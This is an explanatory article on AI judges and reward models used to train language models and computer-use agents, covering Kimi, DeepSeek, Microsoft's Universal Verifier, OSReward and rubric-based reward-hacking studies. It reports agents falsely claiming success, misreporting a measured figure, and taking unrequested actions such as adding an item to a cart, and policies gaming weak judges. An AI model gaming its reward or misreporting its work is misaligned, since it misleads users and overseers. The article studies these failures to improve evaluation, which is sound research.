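Moonshot used K2's rankings mainly for conversation and writing. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), it extended judge rewards to coding agents, search agents and agents that produce things such as documents. The company calls these judges generative reward models, meaning language models that evaluate an attempt by generating text.

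These judges supplement verified rewards. For example, a program might check whether a search agent found the right answer, and a judge might then score qualities such as relevance, level of detail and appearance. If a correct answer earned 1 point and the judge could add at most 0.3, a polished wrong answer could never outscore a plain correct one. Moonshot doesn't publish how much each reward counts, so K2.5 may not have this safeguard. Moonshot also uses several alternative rubrics so that the policy can't optimise for just one.

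Hand-written shaping hasn't disappeared. K2.5 includes an orchestrator, a model that splits a task among several subagents working in parallel. Its reward is

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

where *r*_perf scores the result, *r*_parallel rewards creating subagents, and *r*_finish rewards subtasks that get finished. Without the bonus for creating subagents, the orchestrator tended to do everything itself. With that bonus alone, it could create swarms of subagents for no good reason, which is why Moonshot also rewards finishing.

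Moonshot gradually reduces both λs to zero, so by the end of training the orchestrator gets no bonus for pointless subagents. Unlike Ng and colleagues' potential-based bonuses, Moonshot's can change which policy is best, but only while the λs are above zero. Behavior learned early could still persist after that if the policy has stopped exploring alternatives.

With subagents, K2.5's score on WideSearch, a test of broad information gathering, rose from 72.7% to 79.0%. That comparison doesn't show how much the bonuses contributed. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that Moonshot has published too little detail for others to reproduce the method.

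Moonshot had used another hand-written rule to stop K2 from rambling, which penalised answers that exceeded a length budget. It later found that models trained under rigid budgets couldn't make good use of extra length on hard problems. For K2.5, it alternated between training periods with and without the budget, and applied the budget only to problems that the model already solved often enough. When Moonshot tested this on an earlier model, answers became 25% to 30% shorter with little loss in performance.

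### DeepSeek's change of course

DeepSeek used to be wary of learned rewards, and it trained R1-Zero, a reasoning model from January 2025, without neural reward models because of the risk of reward hacking. Such caution was common. A July 2025 blog post, *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better*, observes that reward hacking had spoiled most attempts to have language models evaluate qualitative work.

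DeepSeek has since adopted a method much like Moonshot's. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it still used programs and tests where they worked, but for tasks that are hard to verify, it wrote rubrics and had the model under training evaluate the trajectories itself. It also used reinforcement learning to train the model directly as a judge, with a small set of varied human annotations. DeepSeek did not return to reward models that output only a number, arguing that a judge that can reason gives more robust scores. Its account of the method includes no error rates.

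In DeepSeek-V4, these rewards shape the released model indirectly. DeepSeek first trains separate specialist models with reinforcement learning, then trains a single model to match the word-by-word predictions of more than ten of them. If a specialist has learned to exploit a judge, the final model can learn the same behavior even if that judge never scored its answers.

Other developers combine judges with rules and monitoring. *AgentOmnia* (2026) describes rule-based and rubric-based rewards for agents, and a system that searches training attempts for signs of reward hacking and uses what it finds to refine the rewards.

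Even the hand-written parts of the reward can make progress look better than it is. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes training a specialist model for office knowledge work with a reward that includes penalties for faults such as repeated tool calls. During training, the reward with penalties rose from 58.9% to 80.2%, while the score for the work itself rose from 69.3% to 80.3%, so about half of the apparent improvement came from avoiding penalties.

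## Computer-use agents: judging success from screenshots

A computer-use agent operates software the way a person does. It looks at a screenshot, then clicks, types or scrolls, and then looks at the next one. An attempt often takes 50 to 200 steps and usually earns a single reward at the end, as Hu, Liu and colleagues note in *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026).

When Kimi K2.5's search agents answer a question, a program can compare the answer with a known one. An agent that fills a shopping basket on a live website produces no answer to compare, and the people training it can't check the shop's database. So a judge has to decide from the screenshots and the agent's own text whether the agent completed the task.

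### Why the record misleads

The evidence that decides whether an agent succeeded may appear in only one screenshot out of a hundred. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma et al., 2026) describes an agent that researched an image-captioning model. In an attempt that otherwise looked fine, the agent reported a 6.2% improvement on a standard measure, although the abstract it had opened gave 2.8%.

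Agents also claim success they haven't achieved. One agent had to find the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set the right filters and sorted by price, then recommended a car even though a cheaper one was visible in the results. A human annotator at first marked this attempt as successful because the method looked careful.

A login wall, a CAPTCHA or a sold-out product can stop an agent that has made no mistake, and the user still ends up with nothing. Other agents complete the task but also do something the user didn't ask for. One agent, asked only to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor, put the sensor in the shopping cart.

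Two earlier judges handle the long record differently. WebVoyager's judge, built for a 2024 benchmark of web tasks, gives GPT-4o the screenshots and the agent's final answer but not the list of actions. WebJudge, from 2025, extracts the key points of the task, selects the most relevant screenshots and reads them with the full list of actions. It ignores the final answer, which the agent may have invented. In earlier tests, WebJudge agreed with people 85.7% of the time and WebVoyager's judge 78.7%.

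AgentRewardBench is a set of 1,302 trajectories with expert labels. For every AI judge tested on it, at least 30% of the attempts that the judge passed were failures. The human labels are debatable too. An expert on Rosset and colleagues' team rechecked 30 attempts labelled as successes and rejected 8. In one of the 8, the agent was supposed to open the item pictured with a desktop screenshot but opened one pictured with a mobile screenshot.

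### The Universal Verifier, step by step

Microsoft's Universal Verifier, from April 2026, splits the judgment into many small ones:

1. A model writes a rubric from the task alone, without seeing the attempt.
2. A model scores the rubric using only the agent's text and actions.
3. A model rates every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion, and the system keeps the few most relevant ones for each.
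4. A model records what those screenshots show about each criterion. The system then drops criteria that turned out not to apply and notes where the rubric's assumptions were wrong.
5. A model rescores the rubric on this evidence. Where a screenshot contradicts the agent, the screenshot wins.
6. A separate check looks for side effects that the rubric didn't anticipate and deducts points for them.
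7. A final call decides whether the user's goal was met.

The system also classifies each failure and locates the step where it happened. To reduce random variation, it can repeat steps 5 to 7 and take the median rubric score and a majority vote on the outcome.

Writing the rubric first matters because a model that has seen the attempt tends to write criteria the attempt can meet. Scoring once without screenshots helps catch invented claims, because a judge that sees everything may fill in the evidence for a claim the agent made without any basis.

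In one example, an agent had to find the best men's face wash according to *GQ* or *Men's Health* and buy it on Amazon. The tenth of 14 screenshots got the top relevance score for identifying the product, and the last got the top score for progress towards the purchase. The verifier took off a point because the agent misspelled the brand name "Cardon" as "Caron".

Judging a typical attempt with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 model calls. Of these, 47 only rated the relevance of a single screenshot, which a smaller model could do. A GRPO group of eight such attempts would need 520 calls.

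Rosset and colleagues credit better rubrics with roughly half of the verifier's improvement during development. Their early rubrics often included requirements that the task didn't ask for, as GPT-5's rubric for ATLAS did with retrieval time. For a task about finding a concert and songs by its performers, an early rubric required ticket prices and web links. The attempt failed with a score of 5 out of 9, but passed with 5 out of 6 when those criteria were removed.

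A second fault was punishing one mistake several times. An agent had to find the member of NSYNC or the Backstreet Boys with the longest surname and report his net worth. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. The verifier deducted points for that choice but gave credit for reporting Timberlake's net worth, because that step was reasonable given the earlier choice.

Some criteria depend on facts that nobody knows in advance. For example, when a user asks the price of a window seat on a direct flight, the price criterion applies only if a direct flight exists.

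### A purchase blocked by a login wall

The verifier returns two results. The outcome is a yes or no to the question of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The process score measures how well the agent worked:

$$r_{\text{proc}}=\frac{\text{points earned on applicable criteria}}{\text{points available on applicable criteria}}$$

Suppose a user asks an agent to put a specific lamp in a shop's basket. The agent finds the lamp, but the shop requires a login and the user hasn't provided a password. If the agent reports this clearly, it gets full marks for process but fails on outcome.

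| What the agent does | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Puts the right lamp in the basket | Full marks | Success |
| Meets the login wall and reports it | Full marks | Failure |
| Gets the right result through another source | Full marks | Success |
| Chooses the wrong lamp | Loses points | Failure |
| Adds the right lamp and an unrequested warranty | Loses points | Failure |

The choice between the two scores would affect what the policy learns in GRPO. Suppose seven of eight attempts stop at the login wall and the eighth succeeds through another shop. If the outcome score is the reward, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.47 and training discourages the other seven, although they made no obvious mistake. If the process score is the reward, all eight may get full marks, in which case every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the successful attempt.

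The outcome seems the better main reward for an agent that should be persistent. The process score is more useful for separating the agent's faults from the website's, but it relies on the judge to decide when an obstacle was beyond the agent's control. The verifier is supposed to deduct points for giving up after one failed try, but it is hard to tell from screenshots whether an agent gave up too soon or was blocked.

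### Tests against human labels

Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on attempts by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. Microsoft's annotators labelled 140 of the attempts, and contractors for the company Browserbase labelled another 106. The table gives the false-positive rate, then the false-negative rate, both for outcomes.

| Judge | Model | 140 attempts | 106 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 0.45 / 0.24 | 0.60 / 0.12 |
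| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-5.2 | 0.10 / 0.44 | 0.28 / 0.18 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.22 / 0.33 | 0.40 / 0.12 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.07 / 0.57 | 0.26 / 0.29 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.01 / 0.32 | 0.08 / 0.31 |

The Universal Verifier rarely accepts a failed attempt, but it rejects almost a third of the successful ones. The older judges, when run with their original models, tend to accept many failed attempts and reject few successful ones.

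The false positive rate of 0.01 is probably too low. The published rates imply about 59 failures among the 140 attempts, so the verifier wrongly passed fewer than one per run on average. More importantly, the team developed the verifier on these same attempts, over 32 experiments.

The 106 attempts are a fairer test, but the contractors who labeled them could revise their labels after seeing the verifier's verdict. The rates in the table use these later labels. Against the contractors' initial, unaided labels, the verifier had a false-positive rate of 0.05 but missed 62% of the successes.

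The contractors changed 34 outcome judgments, 31 of them from success to failure after the verifier had pointed out a fault. In several cases the fault was real, as with the Porsche. But someone who has just read a confident explanation can't check it independently. The revised labels may also make the older judges look worse.

People didn't agree perfectly with each other either. Before seeing the verdicts, two annotators agreed on the outcome 79.6% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects such figures for the agreement expected by chance:

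$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}$$

The annotators' kappa for outcomes was 0.57 before they saw the verdicts and 0.53 afterwards. The verifier's kappa with the revised human labels was 0.58, so it agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. Agreement on the process score was lower, which suggests that judging how well an agent worked is more subjective than judging whether it finished the job. For that score, the annotators' kappa was 0.36 to 0.45, and the verifier's was 0.43.

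### How many rewarded attempts are failures?

Suppose a policy makes 1,000 attempts and 200 succeed. At the rates measured on the 140 attempts, WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o would pass 152 of the successes and 360 of the 800 failures, so about 70% of the rewarded attempts would be failures. The Universal Verifier would pass 136 successes and 8 failures, so about 6% of the rewarded attempts would be failures.

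If *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, the general formula is

$$\text{failures among rewarded attempts}=\frac{(1-p)\times\text{FPR}}{(1-p)\times\text{FPR}+p\times(1-\text{FNR})}$$

where FPR and FNR are the false-positive and false-negative rates. The Universal Verifier gives up 16 rewarded successes compared with the older judge and avoids 352 rewarded failures. That is usually a good trade. On the less favorable rates from the 106 attempts, though, 32% of its rewarded attempts would be failures, compared with 73% for WebVoyager's judge.

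If a judge's errors are random, as assumed earlier, it can still steer training toward success even when 70% of the runs it rewards are failures. One such judge passes 76% of successes and 45% of failures, so a success receives 0.31 more reward on average than a failure. With the Universal Verifier, the difference is 0.67.

### Better design or a better model?

Running the older judges on GPT-5.2 made them much stricter. On the 140 attempts, the false-positive rate of WebVoyager's judge fell from 0.45 to 0.10, but its false-negative rate rose from 0.24 to 0.44. WebJudge's agreement with human labels, measured by kappa, fell from 0.44 to 0.33. Rosset and colleagues conclude that their verifier's advantage comes from its design and not from the model.

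In their own ablation, the model mattered more than that. When GPT-4o both wrote and scored the rubrics, the Universal Verifier had a false-positive rate of 0.36, not far below that of WebVoyager's judge with the same model. When GPT-5.2 wrote the rubrics and GPT-4o scored them, the rate was 0.34. In the example with 200 successes, 42% of the rewarded attempts would be failures if WebVoyager's judge used GPT-5.2, and 62% would be failures if the Universal Verifier used GPT-4o. Getting down to 6% took both the Universal Verifier's design and the newer model.

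The stricter verdicts also lower benchmark scores. On the WebVoyager benchmark, the original judge passed 74.6% of Fara-7B's attempts and the Universal Verifier passed 37.9%. For an agent based on GPT-5, the figures were 90.6% and 71.0%.

### Five thousand lines, and an AI that tried to write them

The Universal Verifier consists of about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts, which its lead developer refined over three weeks. Because one verifier can serve any number of web tasks, this is far less work than writing a reward function for each, but it is still much more than simply asking a model whether the agent succeeded.

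Rosset and colleagues also tried giving the job to an AI agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6. They deleted all the prompts but left the code and gave the agent their design principles. A rule required undoing any change that raised the false-positive rate, and a second agent checked that the prompts contained no test examples.

The agent's verifier levelled off after about a day at a kappa of around 0.55, while the human expert's reached about 0.7. The agent mostly adjusted thresholds and fixed individual mistakes. The expert had noticed a pattern across many rejected attempts and instructed the verifier to separate trivial faults from critical ones, which produced a large improvement.

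The agent did better when it started from the expert's finished version. Its most useful change was to show the outcome judge the rubric score. If the score was at least 95%, the judge had to name a specific critical fault before failing the attempt. This improved on the expert's best result, but the size of the improvement is unclear because identical prompts gave kappas from 0.64 to 0.71.

These results date from the spring of 2026, and a newer model might do better from scratch. The agent also had help that a real newcomer to the problem would lack, including the code, the principles and 140 labelled attempts to test against.

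### Fara-1.5: choosing examples to imitate

Microsoft used the verifier's process score to build Fara-1.5, a family of web agents with 4 to 27 billion parameters. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fara-1.5*, describe how GPT-5.4 attempted tasks on live websites and three checks decided which attempts to keep:

- The Universal Verifier's process score had to be at least 0.8.
- A judge of efficiency, looking for loops and needless clicks, had to give at least 4 out of 5.
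- A third judge checked that the agent had asked the user before irreversible actions, such as submitting a payment, unless it already had permission.

The small models then learned, through supervised training, to imitate the surviving attempts. The judge's scores never served as rewards for reinforcement learning, so its mistakes could do only limited damage, as with the simulated attempts that Moonshot filtered for Kimi K2.

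The process score is a reasonable filter for this purpose. If an agent stops at a login wall and says so, the attempt is worth imitating even though the user got nothing. But the filter is less reliable than you would expect from the outcome figures. On the 106 attempts, the false-positive rate for process was 0.20, although that test defined success and failure by applying the same 0.8 threshold to a human rubric score.

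The 9-billion-parameter Fara-1.5 succeeded on 63.4% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of live websites, compared with 34.1% for Fara-7B. WebJudge with o4-mini graded these tasks, so both figures may be too high. On Microsoft's WebTailBench, graded by a version of the stricter verifier, the success rate rose from 24.1% to 32.3%. The two benchmarks also differ in their tasks, and Fara-1.5 had a better starting model and a better teacher, so these results don't isolate the verifier's contribution.

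*OS-Themis*, by Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), is a cleaner test of filtering. They collected 15,110 attempts at tasks on Android phones and trained two Qwen models to imitate either all of them or only those that a judge marked as successful. Training on all the attempts made both models worse, while training only on those that the paper's own judge had passed raised success on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, by 6.9 percentage points for one model and 5.0 for the other.

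### Frontier judges share a lenient streak

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, July 2026) is a broader test of judges. It contains 1,019 attempts on websites, Windows, Ubuntu and Android. Three people labelled each attempt, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. The labelling took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes per attempt.

Each of 27 models judged whether the agent had succeeded, using the agent's text and actions and the last five screenshots. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate, at 89.7%, with a false-positive rate of 11% and a false-negative rate of 9%. Qwen3-VL-30B, a small open model, marked more than half of the failures as successes.

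Two thirds of all the judges' errors were passing an unfinished task, the most common error for every model. Overall, the judges wrongly passed three attempts for each one they wrongly failed, or about two for the strongest judges. A few models, including GPT-5.2, tended to be too strict instead. GPT-5.2's strictness is consistent with its effect on WebVoyager's judge and suggests that the model accounts for some of the Universal Verifier's caution.

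On 284 especially difficult attempts, the best model's accuracy was 69.7% and the average was 52%. Since 70% of these attempts were failures, a judge that rejected everything would have done as well as the best model. Sun and colleagues chose mostly cases on which the human annotators had disagreed, so these results are more useful for identifying where judges fail than for estimating how often they fail.

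Judges seem to be lenient partly because they rely heavily on what the agent writes. Removing the agent's thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of the verdicts and lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, while showing three screenshots instead of five changed accuracy by less than half a point. The text contains real evidence, such as what the agent typed, but also the agent's claim to have finished.

A majority vote of the top three judges was only about one point more accurate than the best single judge, because the three tended to fail on the same attempts. For 99% of attempts, at least one judge in the pool was right, but voting doesn't identify which one. Rerunning the same judge on the same attempt with some randomness changed 6% to 9% of its verdicts, which matters in training because every verdict becomes a reward.

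Cost is another obstacle. A modest training run of 200 updates, with 16 tasks per update and 16 attempts per task, needs 51,200 verdicts, which Sun and colleagues estimate would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8. They therefore trained a 9-billion-parameter judge, OS-Shepherd, first on about 97,000 examples from attempts where strong judges had agreed, then with reinforcement learning on false claims of success. Training cut the judge's false-positive rate from 40% to 14%, and using it costs about $68 per run. Its accuracy of 86.1% was still below that of frontier models, and filtering by agreement can't remove mistakes that all the strong judges make.

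None of the 27 models ran in a staged system like the Universal Verifier. That system is designed to target the weakness OSReward exposed: it selects screenshots from the whole attempt and gives them priority when they conflict with the agent's text.

### Judges that look for themselves

Sometimes the evidence isn't in the screenshots at all. An agent may have changed a setting or saved a file in a place that never appeared on the screen. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave the judge access to the computer that the agent had just used. Their system, VAGEN, works in three stages and stops as soon as the evidence is clear:

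1. It reads a summary of the agent's actions and looks at the last screenshot.
2. If that isn't enough, it opens earlier screenshots of its choice.
3. If doubt remains, it investigates the computer by running commands or clicking through the software.

For example, VAGEN can open the order page to check whether an agent really bought a book. The summary includes what the agent saw and did but not its plans. This is a sensible precaution in light of OSReward. In Cui and colleagues' tests on a weak agent, an ordinary judge was slightly less accurate when it was given the full record of the agent's text along with the screenshots.

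On desktop tasks from the benchmark OSWorld-Verified, VAGEN's verdicts matched human labels on 92.9% of attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 93.4% of attempts by the weaker UI-TARS-1.5-7B. The best judges that only read the record reached 84.7% and 86.7%. Probing adds considerable work, since checking a Claude attempt took an average of 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the attempt itself. The judge may also change the evidence while probing, so when several checks run on one machine, the researchers forbid actions such as deleting files or changing settings.

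The better verdicts improved training. Cui and colleagues used GRPO to train UI-TARS on 6,000 synthetic tasks, with 16 attempts at each. With VAGEN as the judge, the agent's success rate on OSWorld-Verified rose from 22.4% to 34.3%. With the next best judge, an earlier system that also probes the environment, it reached 30.5%. The benchmark's own test programs did the final scoring, so the gain doesn't just reflect higher scores from VAGEN.

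### OS-Themis and its effect on training

OS-Themis divides the judging among four roles without interacting with the environment. One model picks the milestones that matter, such as opening the camera and taking the photo. Another checks each milestone against the screenshots before and after it. A third looks for gaps in the evidence and can send the milestones back for revision, and a fourth gives the verdict.

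The last role was essential. When Li and colleagues removed it and required every milestone to pass, the system recognised only 5% of successful attempts, because agents often make mistakes along the way and recover. The reviewer made the system stricter. It raised the share of passed attempts that were real successes from 85.7% to 92.8%, but lowered the share of successes the system recognised from 88.4% to 82.3%. The researchers accepted this loss to reward fewer failures.

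They then trained two Qwen3-VL models using GRPO on 96 phone tasks, with four attempts at each. The table shows success rates on AndroidWorld, in percent.

| Judge during training | 4B policy | 8B policy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.3 | 47.6 |
| SEAgent, a specially trained judge | 47.8 | 50.0 |
| ZeroGUI with Qwen3-VL-235B | 46.1 | 51.7 |
| OS-Themis with Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.9 | 53.4 |
| OS-Themis with Qwen3-VL-235B | 51.3 | 54.7 |

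ZeroGUI makes a single judgment from the last few screenshots. In a further trial with 1,024 training tasks, OS-Themis raised the 4B policy to 55.6%, a gain of 10.3 percentage points (reported in the paper as a 10.3% improvement).

Both policies scored higher with OS-Themis, but AndroidWorld has only 116 tasks, so three points equals three or four tasks. On a separate collection of 1,409 attempts, OS-Themis with the 8B model and ZeroGUI with the 235B model had almost the same accuracy (79.3% and 79.6%) and similar rates of both kinds of error. Yet the 4B policy ended up 4.8 points higher with OS-Themis. The gap could be due to chance, or the two judges could make different mistakes at similar rates.

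### When to check the database instead

If a task should change a record, comparing the record before and after is usually better than interpreting screenshots. For Fara-1.5, Microsoft built six imitation services, including email and a calendar, and had full access to their databases. After each attempt, a program listed every changed row, and a judge checked that the changes matched the request and that nothing else had changed. This catches an unrequested calendar event even if no screenshot shows it. Awadallah and colleagues found these verdicts less noisy than the Universal Verifier's and preferred them wherever they could build a task this way.

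For questions that change nothing, they prepared a reference answer in advance, as ART·E's team did.

A language model can write the checking program too. In *CUA-GYM*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent create the starting state of a task and an example of the finished state. A second agent wrote the reward code without seeing how the first had built either state. The two agents revised their work until the code distinguished the two states, and further filters removed ambiguous or impossible tasks. This produced 32,112 tasks in 110 environments, 94 of them imitation websites.

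Trainers need imitation websites because they can't reset a real one, inspect its database or run thousands of attempts on it at once. Building the imitations takes effort, though coding agents now do much of the work. Checking the final state also can't establish whether a hotel recommendation was sensible, or whether the agent read a price or guessed it.

Programs that check final states also make mistakes, often by rejecting valid solutions that their authors hadn't foreseen. The rates that Cui and colleagues published imply that people passed about two thirds of Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts on OSWorld-Verified, while the test programs passed 55.9%. A judge that can inspect the machine may be better for tasks with many acceptable results.

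Training in copies of software carries over to real websites, at least partly. Awadallah and colleagues built copies of four sites, including GitHub and Allrecipes, and trained a model to imitate successful attempts on them. Its success rate on the live sites rose from 73.4% to 83.4%. Wang and colleagues trained models first by imitation, then by reinforcement learning with their generated checks. Success on OSWorld-Verified rose from 54.5% to 62.1% for a 35-billion-parameter model and from 62.2% to 72.6% for a 397-billion-parameter one. The gains were smaller, at 3.7 and 2.0 points, on WebArena, a browser benchmark outside the training environments.

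## Medical and science answers: training against weak and strong judges

The error rates of computer-use judges were mostly measured on fixed collections of attempts. During training, however, the policy changes in response to its judge and can drift towards whatever the judge overrates. Researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, measured this drift on medical and science questions. Each attempt was a single written answer, not an agent's trajectory, so the results apply to agents only by analogy.

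### The older result: quality rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurement of this effect. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the humans. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then trained GPT-3 policies against the smaller models. The small model's score kept climbing, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, the large model's score roughly followed

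$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

where *d* is a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point (the square root of the KL divergence), and α and β are constants fitted to the data. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). The score is back to its starting value at e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the policy could go further before its quality fell. The size of the policy mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion.

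These are old models, and the reward models returned only a number. But *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall has appeared elsewhere, including in methods that train on preferences without a reward model. Gao and colleagues also pointed out that labels may not match what people want, which their experiment could not capture, and the same problem applies to rubrics.

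### Rubrics against plain scores

Scale AI's *Rubrics as Rewards* used a rubric for each question as the training reward. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram patient with severe acidosis over the first four hours. The formula in the reference answer yields 780 units, but safe practice is to give only about 150 at first. An answer earns 5 points for applying the formula, 5 for recommending about 150 units and 4 for explaining why the first correction should be partial, with smaller weights for other details.

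The team trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The best version showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for one score from 1 to 10. Compared with a version that asked for a score without a rubric, it achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

A smaller experiment, trained on HealthBench questions, separates the rubric from the information in it:

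| Reward during training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 10 | 23.9 |
| Score from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| AI-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8 |

Giving the judge a reference answer helped about as much as giving it a rubric written without one, and using both gave the best result. The HealthBench gains call for some caution because GPT-4o-mini also graded the test answers in the main comparison, so a policy that had learned to get high scores from that judge would have scored well on the test too. GPQA-Diamond largely avoids this problem because it has fixed answers, and the gain there was much smaller.

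### One policy, two judges

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues compared training with two judges, GPT-4o-mini and a better one, the open model GPT-OSS-120B. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on either 12,519 medical questions or 19,806 science questions, each with its own rubric. The four main runs used the same training settings.

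The reference judge was a panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which applied the same rubrics to the same answers as the training judge. Before training, the researchers compared each candidate judge's verdicts with the panel's majority vote. The table gives percentages of all verdicts on individual criteria.

| Judge | Domain | Agreed | Wrongly credited | Wrongly rejected |
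|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9 | 10.3 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |

The last two columns, which the paper calls false positives and false negatives, are shares of all verdicts. The starting model met less than a third of the medical criteria, so GPT-4o-mini wrongly marked roughly 15% of the unmet ones as met.

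### Counting the wrong credits

When the training reward rises, some of the gain is real and some comes from the judge's mistakes. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues looked every 25 training steps at the criteria that the judge had just started to credit:

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

Suppose the judge credits criteria worth 20 points at step 100 that it didn't credit at step 75. If the whole panel rejects criteria worth 8 of those points, the exploitation rate is 40%. A criterion doesn't count as exploitation if the panel disagrees about it.

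| Domain | Judge: GPT-4o-mini | Judge: GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the new credits the policy received were for things that the panel judged were not in its answers. This rate can rise even if the number of mistakes does not, because few valid new credits remain once a policy has made most of the real improvements it can. It needs to be read alongside a measure of quality.

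The panel's own score in that run rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36, while the training judge's score kept going up. HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, gave a similar picture for the two medical runs:

| Training step | GPT-4o-mini as judge (%) | GPT-OSS-120B as judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 300 | 28.2 | 31.7 |
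| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

The two runs stayed within about a point of each other for 200 steps, then separated. According to the paper's text, the weak-judge run lost 25% of its gain after the peak, but the published scores imply about 19%. Even at the end, the weak-judge policy scored 6 points higher than the model it started from. Training against the weak judge helped for a while and then did mild harm, and the training reward could not be used to tell when to stop.

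Larger policies wrote better answers, according to the panel, but exploited the weak judge at a similar rate, roughly as the results of Gao and colleagues would suggest. With 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical run with the weak judge again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Each setting had only one training run.

### Three ways to credit what isn't there

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three kinds of judge mistake. One criterion from their medical rubrics illustrates all three. It requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, leading to hemodilution (thinner blood). The answers in the table are invented.

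| Mistake | Share of cases | An answer the judge might wrongly credit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | "Plasma volume increases more than red cell mass." (Hemodilution is missing.) |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | "Mild anemia is common in pregnancy." (The judge fills in the mechanism.) |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | "The blood changes in many ways during pregnancy." (Only the topic matches.) |

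GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but each type made up nearly the same share of both models' mistakes. The researchers take this as a sign that the mistakes come from checking rubrics rather than from one model's weaknesses. That may be right, but the categories are broad and another language model assigned the cases to them, which could make any two judges look alike.

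*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a real case in which a patient who has had a stent fitted asks how often to go for checkups and whether that varies by region. One criterion requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The policy's answer says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives it credit for asking.

They then tested how much the credit a judge gives depends on the required content. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers that had earned credit, removing whatever satisfied a criterion and leaving the general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the criteria it had credited before, and the much newer GPT-5.4-mini still credited 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 removed general remarks instead, the judges still credited 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively. The test relies on GPT-5.5 having removed everything relevant, but even if it sometimes missed a sentence, these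 judges seem to have responded largely to an answer's tone and topic.

Fan and Yoon also trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench conversations with each of these judges. In both runs, the training reward rose while the score from three stronger models fell. So the problem isn't limited to a judge from 2024, although both judges were small, cheap models.

### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

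A frontier panel is expensive to run throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper way to see when a policy has stopped improving, which they call the self-internalization gap:

1. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten answers to each test question.
2. They compute how probable the policy finds each token of those answers with the rubric in the prompt.
3. They remove the rubric and compute the probabilities of the same tokens again.
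4. They average the difference:

$$\Delta=\operatorname{mean}\big[\log p(\text{token}\mid\text{question})-\log p(\text{token}\mid\text{question, rubric})\big]$$

If the average is −0.3, a typical token is about 74% as probable without the rubric as with it. An average nearer zero means that the policy, without the rubric, writes more like it would with it.

In the four main runs, this number correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of the score's own peak. With the weak judge, it stalled or reversed partway through training, while the training reward peaked at or near the end. The practical benefit was small. In the medical runs with the weak judge, at all three policy sizes, stopping when this number peaked lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the highest training reward.

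The signal works because a policy that can see the rubric does very well. With the medical rubric in its prompt, the starting model scored 0.75 with the panel, about twice the best score that training with the weak judge achieved without the rubric. But the signal measures only progress towards answers that satisfy the rubric, so it doesn't measure qualities the rubric omits. In the runs with the strong judge, it kept improving even as the answers got worse in other ways.

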